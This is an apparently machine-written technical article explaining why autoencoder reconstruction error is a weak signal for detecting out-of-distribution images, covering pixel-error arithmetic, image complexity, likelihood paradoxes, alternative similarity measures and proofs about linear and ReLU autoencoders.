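# Why autoencoder reconstruction error works poorly for detecting images with unfamiliar content

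## How reconstruction error became a test for unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign one of their known labels to every image, often with high confidence, even when none fits. One of the oldest methods uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, then measure the difference between each new image and its rebuilt copy, which is called the reconstruction error. They treat a high error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

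The check fails when the network copies an unfamiliar image well, which can easily happen. In *Closed-Loop Transcription via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of ten things: airplanes, cars, ships, trucks, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses. They then gave it photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes, and it reproduced lions, wolves and snakes with high image quality. Dai and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted a good general model of images, but a detector of unfamiliar images would need the network to reproduce them poorly. Their evidence is a set of randomly chosen pictures without error values, and they trained without a pixel-by-pixel loss, so the experiment doesn't test the usual detector, but it does show that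 a network can copy a snake without having trained on any.

### From image to alarm

An autoencoder consists of an encoder *g*, which turns an image *x* (a list of *n* numbers) into a code of *d* numbers, and a decoder *h*, which turns the code back into *n* numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so *n* is 3,072, while *d* might be 128. The narrow layer that holds the code is the bottleneck, and the space of possible codes is the latent space. The method makes little sense without a bottleneck because, as Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, a network whose code is as large as its input can learn to pass any input straight through, familiar or not.

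Training adjusts *g* and *h* until the copies of the training images lie close to the originals. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixel values:

MSE(x, x̂) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where x̂ = h(g(x))

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a copy that is off by 0.1 everywhere has a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.01. A copy with one value in a hundred off by 1 and the rest correct has the same MSE. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) defines the anomaly score as the MSE on a new image, the same error that training minimizes.

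To turn the score into a yes-or-no alarm, the engineer needs a threshold. A common method is to set aside some familiar images, compute their errors and place the threshold at a high percentile of those errors. At the 95th percentile, about one familiar image in twenty will set off a false alarm. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) calibrates a detector this way, but with probability scores instead of reconstruction errors. The method is attractive because it requires no examples of unfamiliar images, but without them the engineer can't estimate how many will fall below the threshold and be missed.

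Two astronomy projects show how much this choice matters. *J-PLUS* (2026) applies an autoencoder to the measured spectra of astronomical sources and notes that the number of outliers depends on the chosen threshold. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) compares errors with those on its training maps and treats both unusually small and unusually large errors as suspicious. This two-sided rule is useful only if some unfamiliar inputs are easier to reconstruct than familiar ones.

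### Where the method came from

The mathematics goes back to Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989), who studied autoencoders with only linear layers. At its optimum, such a network does the same job as principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest.

Autoencoders came into use as novelty detectors in the 1990s. In 1995 Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck trained them on examples of a single class and rejected new examples with a large error; one of their tasks was to spot faults in helicopter gearboxes. In the same year Hecht-Nielsen described "replicator" networks, which reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. Hawkins and colleagues used such networks in 2002 to rank outliers in tables of data, including network traffic records. The usual reference for the deep-learning version is Sakurada and Yairi (2014), who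 worked on spacecraft telemetry. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) credits them with a pioneering application. None of this early work was about recognising what a photograph depicts.

The move to images came quickly after that, helped by the fact that training needs neither labels nor examples of anomalies. By 2025 Bouman and Heskes could list industrial inspection, medical imaging, structural monitoring and video surveillance among the uses. Researchers also carried the test over to other kinds of model:

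- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that outputs a mean and a variance instead of a single code, and its decoder works from a random draw. Training balances good copies against a penalty for codes that stray from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The result also gives an estimate of how probable an image is, so a VAE offers a second possible alarm, low likelihood.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. It consists of a generator that turns random codes into images and a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. A detector searches the latent space for the code whose output best matches the test image (GAN inversion) and scores the remaining difference, as the medical-imaging method AnoGAN did in 2017.
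- A diffusion denoiser is a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones. A detector adds noise to the test image, runs the denoiser and measures how far the result lies from the original.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a new horse image from the same collection is ID and a snake image from CIFAR-100 is OOD. Sources can differ in several ways, and a detector that catches one kind of difference may miss another.

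A semantic shift changes what the image depicts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign shown to a detector built for European roads. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) isolates this kind of shift in small photographs by keeping 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as flowers, fruits and insects. It leaves out classes like bear and fox, which are too similar to CIFAR-10's dog and cat.

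A covariate shift changes how an image looks but not its label, as when a picture of a horse is blurred. Formally, the input distribution p(x) changes, while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues mention a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and a worn camera that takes blurred pictures. The standard test set is CIFAR-10-C, which applies common corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. *TASTE* (2026) uses it as its example of low-level covariate shift.

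Researchers also sort OOD images by distance. Near-OOD images resemble the training images in overall look, while far-OOD images clearly differ. Relative to CIFAR-10, the wolves in CIFAR-100 are near, the street-view house numbers in SVHN are far, and random noise is further still. However, the OpenOOD framework for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, defines "near" by similarity in meaning rather than look. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) accordingly lists iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as far-OOD, although its images look much like many pictures in ImageNet. This distinction matters for any score computed from pixels, because such scores depend on how an image looks.

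### Measuring a detector: AUROC

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution image gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting as half.

Four images are enough to work it out by hand. Suppose an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 gives these (invented) errors:

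| Image | Status | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Horse on a plain field | ID | 0.010 |
| Truck in front of a leafy hedge | ID | 0.030 |
| Snake on sand | OOD | 0.020 |
| Leopard in grass | OOD | 0.040 |

The two OOD images and two ID images form four OOD-ID pairs. The leopard scores above both the horse and the truck, while the snake scores above the horse but below the truck. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. No threshold gets all four images right. At 0.025 the detector flags the truck and misses the snake, and at 0.015 it catches the snake but still flags the truck.

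Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the snake's error were 0.005 and the leopard's 0.020, only the pair of leopard and horse would be in the right order, and the AUROC would fall to 0.25. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones. This happened when Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood to detect house numbers from SVHN. The AUROC was 0.161, so the house number had the higher likelihood in roughly five pairs out of six. Likelihood differs from reconstruction error, but the VAE also reconstructed the house numbers surprisingly well.

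### Three premises

The reasoning behind the alarm looks like a single assumption, and papers usually state it as one. It is easier to test as three:

1. The model rebuilds familiar images well.
2. The model rebuilds unfamiliar images badly.
3. The size of the pixel error tracks the difference in content.

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list the first two as the assumptions of autoencoder methods. They also give the GAN version, in which some code generates a close match for a normal image but no code does so for an abnormal one. The third premise, which mostly goes unstated, is needed because "well" and "badly" describe how a picture looks to a viewer, whereas the detector has only a number.

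Premise 1 is the least controversial, since training aims directly at it, but it requires a bottleneck that isn't too small. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe two opposite failures. A model with too little capacity may keep what the familiar groups have in common but lose what is particular to each, so that familiar images get large errors. With too much capacity, the set of images that the model can output may grow well beyond the familiar ones, so that anomalies get small errors. Premise 1 therefore favours a wider bottleneck and premise 2 a narrower one, and there may be no width that satisfies both.

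### The compression argument for premise 2

The usual argument, made for instance in *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples* (2024), is that encoding filters out features the network has not learned, so the copy lacks them. A stronger version relies on counting. A CIFAR-sized image takes 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, so there are 2^24,576 possible images. A code of 128 numbers at 16 bits each holds 2,048 bits, so the decoder has at most 2^2,048 different outputs, however it is trained, and the model must get nearly every possible image at least slightly wrong. Training shapes this limited set of outputs to lower the average error on familiar images. If those include horses but not snakes, an output that looks like a snake does nothing to lower that average, and it takes the place of one that could match a horse more closely.

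Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, supplies the next step. Let X be the set of all familiar images and S the set of their codes, and suppose that the decoder turns every code in S into a familiar image. Now encode a snake, *z*. If its code lands in S, the output is a familiar image, perhaps a frog, and so cannot be the snake. It follows that the error is at least the distance from the snake to the nearest familiar image:

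‖z − h(g(z))‖ ≥ min ‖z − x‖ over all x in X

The further an image lies from everything familiar, the larger its reconstruction error has to be. Yamaç and colleagues describe an ideal network that maps every input to the nearest point in the familiar set, so that the reconstruction error equals the input's distance from that set. If real autoencoders behaved this way, reconstruction error would be a well-founded measure of how unfamiliar an image is.

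Some autoencoders do turn unfamiliar images into familiar ones. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022), autoencoders with very short codes, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, turned foreign images into MNIST digits. *The model is the message* (2025) reported a similar result for a small autoencoder trained on a narrow class of planetary images, which mapped unfamiliar inputs to known parts of its latent space. Denouden and colleagues trained on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. Reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the familiar digit was 1, but the best result for 8 was 0.778, a large drop for such simple images.

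The argument requires the snake's code to fall inside S, a precondition Zhou states explicitly. If the code falls outside S, nothing prevents the decoder from reproducing the snake well. The counting step is also of limited help, because almost all of the 2^24,576 possible images are static, which few people need to detect. A photograph of a snake belongs to the tiny remainder, along with the horses and trucks, and is made up of the same sort of edges, shadows and patches of ground. A decoder that can combine those parts freely may therefore have an output close to the snake.

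### From pixel distance to content

Even where the compression argument holds in full, it only establishes a distance between pixel values. Premise 3 is needed to link that distance to a difference in what the images depict, and there is much less argument for it than for premise 2. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (de Goede, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on networks that compress pictures for image generators, gives a simple counterexample in which a small bird against an open sky can be reconstructed as a blob of similar colours and add little to the total pixel error. Conversely, Salehi and colleagues note that a perfect copy shifted by one pixel has a high error, although it depicts exactly what the original does.

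## What pixel error measures in an image

How much a one-pixel shift costs depends on the picture. Take an image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1), and suppose that the decoder draws them perfectly but one pixel too far to the right. Every black pixel now faces a white one, so each squared difference is 1:

MSE = (1/n) · n · 1² = 1

The shifted stripes have an MSE of 1, the worst possible score on this scale. A blank grey rectangle is off by 0.5 at every pixel, so its MSE is 0.25. Its error is a quarter of that of the shifted stripes, although it depicts nothing.

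The stripes are an extreme case of a general rule. If an image's pixel values have variance σ² and neighbouring pixels have correlation ρ, a one-pixel shift produces a mean squared error of about 2σ²(1 − ρ). A blank copy in the image's average brightness produces an error of σ², which is lower whenever ρ is below one half. For the stripes, σ² is 0.25 and ρ is −1, so the errors are again 1 for the shift and 0.25 for the blank copy. Over a sky or a wall, ρ might be 0.95, and the shift produces only a tenth of the blank copy's error. For grass, fur and gravel, ρ is somewhere in between.

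This arithmetic also affects what the network learns. Suppose the code is too short to record whether a black or a white stripe comes first. A decoder that guesses the order has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5, while one that outputs plain grey always has an error of 0.25. Training on MSE therefore favours grey, and real autoencoders tend to blur fine detail for the same reason. *Anomaly Detection By Autoencoder Based On Weighted Frequency Domain Loss* (2021) describes how this blurring leaves large errors in normal images too, which are hard to tell from the errors in abnormal regions.

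Medical scans have the same problem. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe a CT image of a heart whose reconstruction shows the same heart slightly deformed. The pixel error between the two images can be very large.

### A wrong object against a wrong texture

Because MSE is an average, an object's contribution depends on how much of the image it covers. Suppose that a decoder replaces a small snake with something else. The wrong object covers 5% of the pixels and differs from the snake by 0.3 in brightness, so it adds

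0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045

Suppose that the decoder gets the snake right but is off by 0.1 everywhere because it smooths the texture of the sand. That adds 0.1² = 0.01, more than twice as much. The wrong object would have to cover about 11% of the image to add the same amount of error.

An extra error of 0.0045 is easier to detect when the errors of familiar images vary less. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 (an invented figure), the AUROC for detecting images with the wrong object is about 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

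Reconstruction error varies a lot even among familiar images. *ARES* (2022) trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and found that an error of 0.06 would be high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. It proposes judging each image's error relative to similar training images, which should remove some of this variation but can't give a small object more weight in the error.

### Why smooth images are easy to copy

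An image of one even colour is the easiest to reconstruct. Three numbers describe it completely, and the photographs used to train a decoder contain many even areas, such as skies and walls. The decoder can probably reproduce a blank blue card almost perfectly, even if no card appeared in training.

Low contrast also keeps the error low. A copy that captures only the image's average colour has an error equal to the variance of the pixel values, σ². In a foggy scene whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.05, that error is 0.0025, less than the wrong snake added in the example above. So an autoencoder can fail completely to copy what is in the fog and still get a low score. For a linear autoencoder that copies flat images exactly, halving an image's contrast cuts the error to a quarter, whatever the image depicts.

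Smoothness affects pixel error separately from contrast. Any image is a sum of waves. Slow waves make up broad gradients and fast ones make up fine detail, and the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors in the individual waves. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) notes that slow waves carry most of the variation in natural images. An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck therefore lowers its average error most by keeping the slow waves and dropping many of the fast ones. The remaining error roughly measures the amount of fine detail in the image, so a sharp photograph of a familiar horse can have a higher error than a soft photograph of an unfamiliar snake.

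In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) measured how reconstruction error varies with image complexity, using the autoencoders inside the image generators Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky. They cut photographs into 128 × 128 pixel patches and estimated each patch's complexity from its file size after JPEG compression. Error rose with file size, and patches of a single colour were among the easiest to reconstruct. In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) found a similar tendency in images of particle collisions and called it complexity bias.

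### A test with blurred photographs

If smoothness alone can lower the error, then blurring a photograph should make the detector score it as more normal. Yamaç and colleagues tested this in 2026 by passing 200 video frames through a variational autoencoder, each in a clean version and at five levels of motion blur. The test is useful here because the blur, a covariate shift, changes only the amount of detail and leaves the content the same.

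They report the quality of the copies as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE) for pixel values between 0 and 1, so a higher value means a better copy. The network rebuilt the clean frames at 27.59 decibels on average and the most strongly blurred ones at 37.01. That gap of 9.42 decibels corresponds to an almost ninefold difference in MSE. The blurred "anomalies" were much easier to copy than the clean frames, and the AUROC fell steadily as the blur grew, from 0.355 at the mildest level to 0.035 at the strongest.

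The variational autoencoder was a ready-made one from Stable Diffusion, which Yamaç and colleagues did not train on their own clean images. It shows how a general-purpose image compressor behaves, and a detector trained for the task might behave differently. They also trained a plain autoencoder, about a hundredth of the size, on 8,693 clean photographs. The AUROC for both networks, averaged within each type of degradation, was:

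| Degradation | Test settings | Variational autoencoder | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 7 | 0.133 | 0.568 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.791 | 0.440 |
| Underwater | 3 | 0.449 | 0.295 |
| All | 16 | 0.452 | 0.504 |

The variational autoencoder's results mostly fit the explanation that error depends on how much detail an image contains. Noise and rain streaks add fine structure and raise the error, while blur removes structure and lowers it. The rain and underwater results are harder to interpret because Yamaç and colleagues compared those images with clean photographs of other scenes, cropped from very high-resolution originals. Differences in content and sharpness may therefore account for part of the score.

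The plain autoencoder also failed, but because its code holds three quarters as many numbers as the image, which lets it copy nearly everything. It reconstructed strongly blurred frames almost as accurately as clean ones (62.72 versus 63.04 decibels). Only the noise, which is hard to compress, stood out reliably.

### Simple images and high likelihood

Researchers had already found the same pattern in likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to an image, which many had assumed would be low for unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption by training Glow, a network that converts an image into a code of the same size through reversible steps, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs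 averaged 3.46, while the house numbers in SVHN averaged 2.39. Glow therefore assigned the unfamiliar images higher likelihood, by roughly 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. Images of one constant colour scored lowest, at 0.59. PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one after another, also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the training photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the house numbers' higher likelihood to their lower contrast. The house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. A model fitted to widely spread data puts its highest density near the middle, where less varied data lie. Nalisnick and colleagues derived this approximately for a restricted form of Glow. They also tested it directly by pulling the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both collections.

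In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues started with images of random noise and reduced their complexity by averaging the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single flat colour. Likelihood rose at every step. Across a dozen image collections, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image file, so a file compressor could produce nearly the same ranking as the neural network. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity has a strong influence in diffusion models too.

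Serrà and colleagues then subtracted the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, so that an image no longer scores as normal just for being simple. With Glow, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's but show different things, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736, and with a second model from 0.526 to 0.535. Correcting for complexity evidently leaves much of the problem of recognising new content unsolved.

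The paradox may have more to do with probability in many dimensions than with neural networks. In a bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 independent values with variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072), so the point of highest density is very untypical. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether an image's likelihood is typical instead of whether it is high. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reproduced the paradox with a plain multivariate bell curve fitted to CIFAR-10, which gave an AUROC of 0.02 for house numbers. They also separated the two collections with an AUROC of 0.95 using only linear correlations between pixels. A detector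 can therefore do well on this popular pair without using any information about content.

Glow also shows how far apart likelihood and reconstruction error can be. Because its steps are reversible, it can rebuild any image exactly, apart from rounding. Its reconstruction error is zero for horses and house numbers alike, while their likelihoods differ by thousands of bits. In a variational autoencoder the two are related, since training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

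log p(x) ≥ (expected log-probability of x given its code) − (penalty for an unusual code)

If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise with fixed variance, the first term is a constant minus a multiple of the expected squared error. The bound then combines reconstruction error with the penalty. The likelihood results therefore don't by themselves prove anything about reconstruction error, but they show that a second pixel-based score depends heavily on image simplicity.

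### Clothing, digits and the wrong formula

One famous failure has a more mundane cause. FashionMNIST is a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, in the same format as the MNIST digits. Several teams reported that models trained on the clothing gave the digits higher likelihood. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, traced poor results on this pair to the formula that many autoencoders used to compare an image with its copy. The Bernoulli likelihood treats each pixel as a coin toss, although pixels can be grey. As an error to be minimised, it is the cross-entropy:

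error = −[x · log x̂ + (1 − x) · log(1 − x̂)]

With this formula, even a perfect copy can have a high error. A mid-grey pixel copied exactly, with x and x̂ both 0.5, has an error of 0.693, while a black pixel copied wrongly as 0.1 has an error of only 0.105. MSE ranks the two correctly, giving 0 and 0.01. The digits are mostly black background and the clothing has many grey pixels, so the digits would have a much lower error even if both were copied perfectly. Yong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between an image's Bernoulli log-likelihood and its share of black pixels.

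Replacing the formula solved this case. For an ordinary autoencoder trained on clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits was 0.230 with the Bernoulli formula and 0.978 with a fixed-variance Gaussian formula, which ranks images in the same order as MSE. The reconstructed digits were already poor and looked more like clothing, but the Bernoulli score did not reflect this.

The same change did not help with colour photographs. When Yong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the squared-error version had an AUROC of 0.038. When they swapped the two datasets, the AUROC was 0.972. One would expect this asymmetry if the score mostly ranks images by difficulty. Yong and colleagues also found that the CIFAR-10 network had reproduced the house numbers closely.

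### Better ways to compare two images

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. For each window it uses the two averages (μ and μ̂), the two variances (σ² and σ̂²) and the covariance between the images (κ):

SSIM = [(2μμ̂ + c₁) / (μ² + μ̂² + c₁)] · [(2κ + c₂) / (σ² + σ̂² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If a copy is slightly too bright everywhere, its pattern of variation is intact and SSIM stays close to 1, whereas MSE counts the offset at every pixel. The blank grey copy of the stripes has no variation, so SSIM rates it poorly, close to 0. But SSIM still scores the shifted stripes lower than the blank copy, at almost −1, because they are dark exactly where the originals are light.

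*Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders* (Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues, 2018) used SSIM to find flaws in woven fabrics and nanofibre materials and reported large gains over per-pixel errors. SSIM suits these flaws because it measures local structure, and they disturb a regular texture. But according to the 2021 paper on frequency-weighted training, the method's accuracy depends on settings that are hard to choose without enough validation data.

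Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the responses they produce at several layers of a network trained to classify photographs. At each layer, it weights the differences between the two sets of responses and averages them over the image, then it adds up the results from all the layers. Deeper layers respond to larger patches, so a small shift usually matters less there than in the raw pixels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, collected human judgements of which images look alike and found that such features matched them much better than PSNR or SSIM did.

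The choice of distance can make a large practical difference. Ricker and colleagues wanted to tell generated images from real photographs, using the fact that a generator's own autoencoder copies generated images more accurately than real ones. On images from an early Stable Diffusion version, average precision was 0.534 with MSE, 0.808 with SSIM and 0.959 with LPIPS, where guessing would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. This is a different task from recognising unfamiliar content, but all three distances were applied to the same copies.

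### When the copy is faithful

All these distances compare the test image with its own copy. If the copy is exact, the distance is zero, whether it is computed from pixels, windows or deep features. A faithful copy of a snake also shows a snake, so the two images don't differ in content. The training images affect the score only through the errors the model makes when copying the test image.

A better distance can therefore help when the copy has the wrong content but similar pixels, like a small bird turned into a blob, or the right content but different pixels, like the deformed heart. Neither is the case when the CIFAR-10 autoencoder reproduces house numbers.

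In practice, an autoencoder never copies an image exactly, and Ricker and colleagues showed that even tiny errors can carry information. When they computed LPIPS from one layer at a time, the second of five layers worked best. Average precision on the same early Stable Diffusion images fell from 0.979 at that layer to 0.867 at the fifth. They concluded that fine-grained details cause the higher errors. Such errors are useful for detecting generated images but much less promising for telling a snake from a horse.

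Yamaç and colleagues retrained their plain autoencoder with artificially degraded photographs but kept pixel error as the score. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the reconstruction of a degraded image away from that image and towards the clean original. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.889 on blur and from 0.504 to 0.929 over all 16 settings. The artificial degradations included several kinds of blur, so the network had some preparation for the blur test, but they included no rain or underwater scenes. Yamaç and colleagues still list pixel distance as a limitation of the method, since an anomaly close to the familiar images in pixel terms remains hard to detect.

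## Proofs that unfamiliar images can have low reconstruction error

The method depends heavily on premise 2, the assumption that the model reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, because a better distance measure doesn't help when the reconstruction is accurate. Algebra is enough to disprove this assumption for autoencoders with only linear layers, and parts of the argument also apply to deeper networks and diffusion denoisers.

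### Three points on a line

Suppose that an image has only two pixels and that the familiar images are (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Principal component analysis (PCA) with a one-number code starts by subtracting the average image, (2,2). It then finds the direction in which the images vary most, which is the diagonal v = (1,1)/√2. The code is an image's position along this direction, and the decoder turns the position back into an image:

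code = v · (x − mean)

copy = mean + code × v

The familiar images have the codes −1.41, 0 and 1.41, and the model copies all three exactly.

The image (100,100) is 137 units from the nearest familiar image, but its reconstruction error is zero. Subtracting the mean leaves (98,98), which gives a code of about 138.6, and the decoder returns (2,2) + (98,98) = (100,100). The image (2,3) is only one unit from (2,2) and from (3,3), but its code of 0.71 decodes to (2.5,2.5), for an MSE of 0.25. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would flag (2,3) and pass (100,100).

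Pythagoras's theorem explains the result. An image's squared distance from the mean is the sum of a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

| Image | Squared distance from mean | Part along the line | Part at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2,3) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (100,100) | 19,208 | 19,208 | 0 |

The reconstruction error is the last column divided by the number of pixels, and the part along the line doesn't affect it. The code still contains that part, and a code of 138.6 is 98 standard deviations from the average. Denouden and colleagues therefore added a distance between codes to their score.

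Zhou argues that an unfamiliar image must have a large error if its code falls among the familiar codes. The example is consistent with this argument because the unfamiliar image's code falls far outside the familiar ones, where the decoder's output continues along the same line.

### Every linear autoencoder has such a subspace

The same reasoning works for images with *n* pixel values and codes of *d* numbers. PCA keeps *d* directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other. Let V be the matrix with these directions as its columns. After subtracting the mean, the encoder computes Vᵀx and the decoder multiplies the result by V, so the copy is VVᵀx. The proof then takes three steps:

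1. Choose any code c and let a = Vc. This image is a mixture of the *d* directions, in the proportions that c specifies.
2. The model's copy of a is VVᵀa = VVᵀVc.
3. Because the directions have length one and are at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix. The copy is therefore Vc, which is a itself.

Nothing in these steps limits the size of c. Bouman and Heskes add that such an image can be arbitrarily far from all the training images at once. They start at the outer edge of the training images' projections onto the subspace and move outwards within it, which keeps the error at zero while the distance to every training image grows without limit.

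A linear autoencoder does the same job as PCA at its optimum, so the proof covers it too. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), Baldi and Hornik also proved that its training error has no other valleys for training to get stuck in. All other points where the slope is zero are saddle points, from which some direction still leads downhill. The individual weights aren't unique. One can multiply the decoder by any invertible matrix C and the encoder by its inverse, and the two cancel:

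(VC)(C⁻¹Vᵀ) = VVᵀ

Two trained networks may therefore assign different codes to the same image, but they produce identical copies and errors. Bias terms don't change this, since the best biases just subtract the mean and add it back, as Bouman and Heskes show.

Baldi and Hornik also stated, several years before anyone used autoencoders as novelty detectors, that a new input's error is exactly its distance to the subspace. The error of a linear autoencoder therefore measures how far an image is from a flat surface that passes through the familiar images and extends well beyond them.

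A nonlinear hidden layer doesn't necessarily help. Bourlard and Kamp showed in 1988 that an autoencoder with one narrow hidden layer and linear outputs can't have a lower training error than PCA, whatever function its hidden units apply. This is because all its reconstructions are mixtures of *d* fixed patterns, and PCA finds the best *d* patterns. A network with sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response curve, can approach PCA's training error by keeping the inputs to those units small enough to stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve. It then behaves like PCA on the training images and on images within some distance of them.

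For CIFAR-10 and a code of 128 numbers, the subspace contains every image made by adding a mixture of 128 fixed patterns to the average photograph. The model reconstructs all of these images exactly, whether or not the mixtures occur in photographs of horses or trucks.

### What ReLU units do beyond the data

Most image networks have several nonlinear layers, most commonly made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Within any region of inputs where the same ReLUs output zero, the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this property to study classifiers, but its lemma about these regions also applies to autoencoders.

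A network with N such units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, so a straight path can't leave it and come back. A straight path from the origin therefore changes region only finitely many times and eventually stays in one region, and the network is linear along the rest of the path. This also holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections and average or max pooling.

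The lemma doesn't establish how far out the last change occurs. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on simple curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range. The fit was nearly perfect in every case (R² above 0.99), and the outputs became linear almost immediately outside that range. For very wide two-layer networks, they also proved that the difference from the final slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance.

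However, a copy that changes linearly isn't necessarily accurate. Along a path of images tx, with t growing, the copy in the outermost region is t·Mx + b for some fixed matrix M and constant b. The error is the length of

t(x − Mx) − b

If Mx equals x, the error stays constant however far the path goes. Otherwise the squared error eventually grows with t², and the detector works as intended. A ReLU autoencoder therefore fails far from the data only in directions where its decoder still inverts its encoder.

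Bouman and Heskes describe a simple case in which unfamiliar images have low reconstruction error. If the familiar images are two-pixel images with equal pixel values, an encoder can compute max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2) and a decoder can output that number twice. The network then reconstructs (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) exactly, but it also reconstructs (100,100) exactly, even though that point is far from the others. The ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs, so the network reconstructs (−5,−5) as (0,0), with a mean squared error of 25. The failure therefore occurs in only one direction here, and a bias term would change where it starts. For more complicated data, Bouman and Heskes provide experiments instead of a proof.

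They trained small ReLU autoencoders that compressed each point to one number, using 100 training points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They found an area well outside the cloud of training points where the MSE was below 0.1, lower than in much of the area the training points occupied. On the other side of the cloud, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but the error was still low in places. When the training points formed a curved band, the areas of low error beyond its ends were larger.

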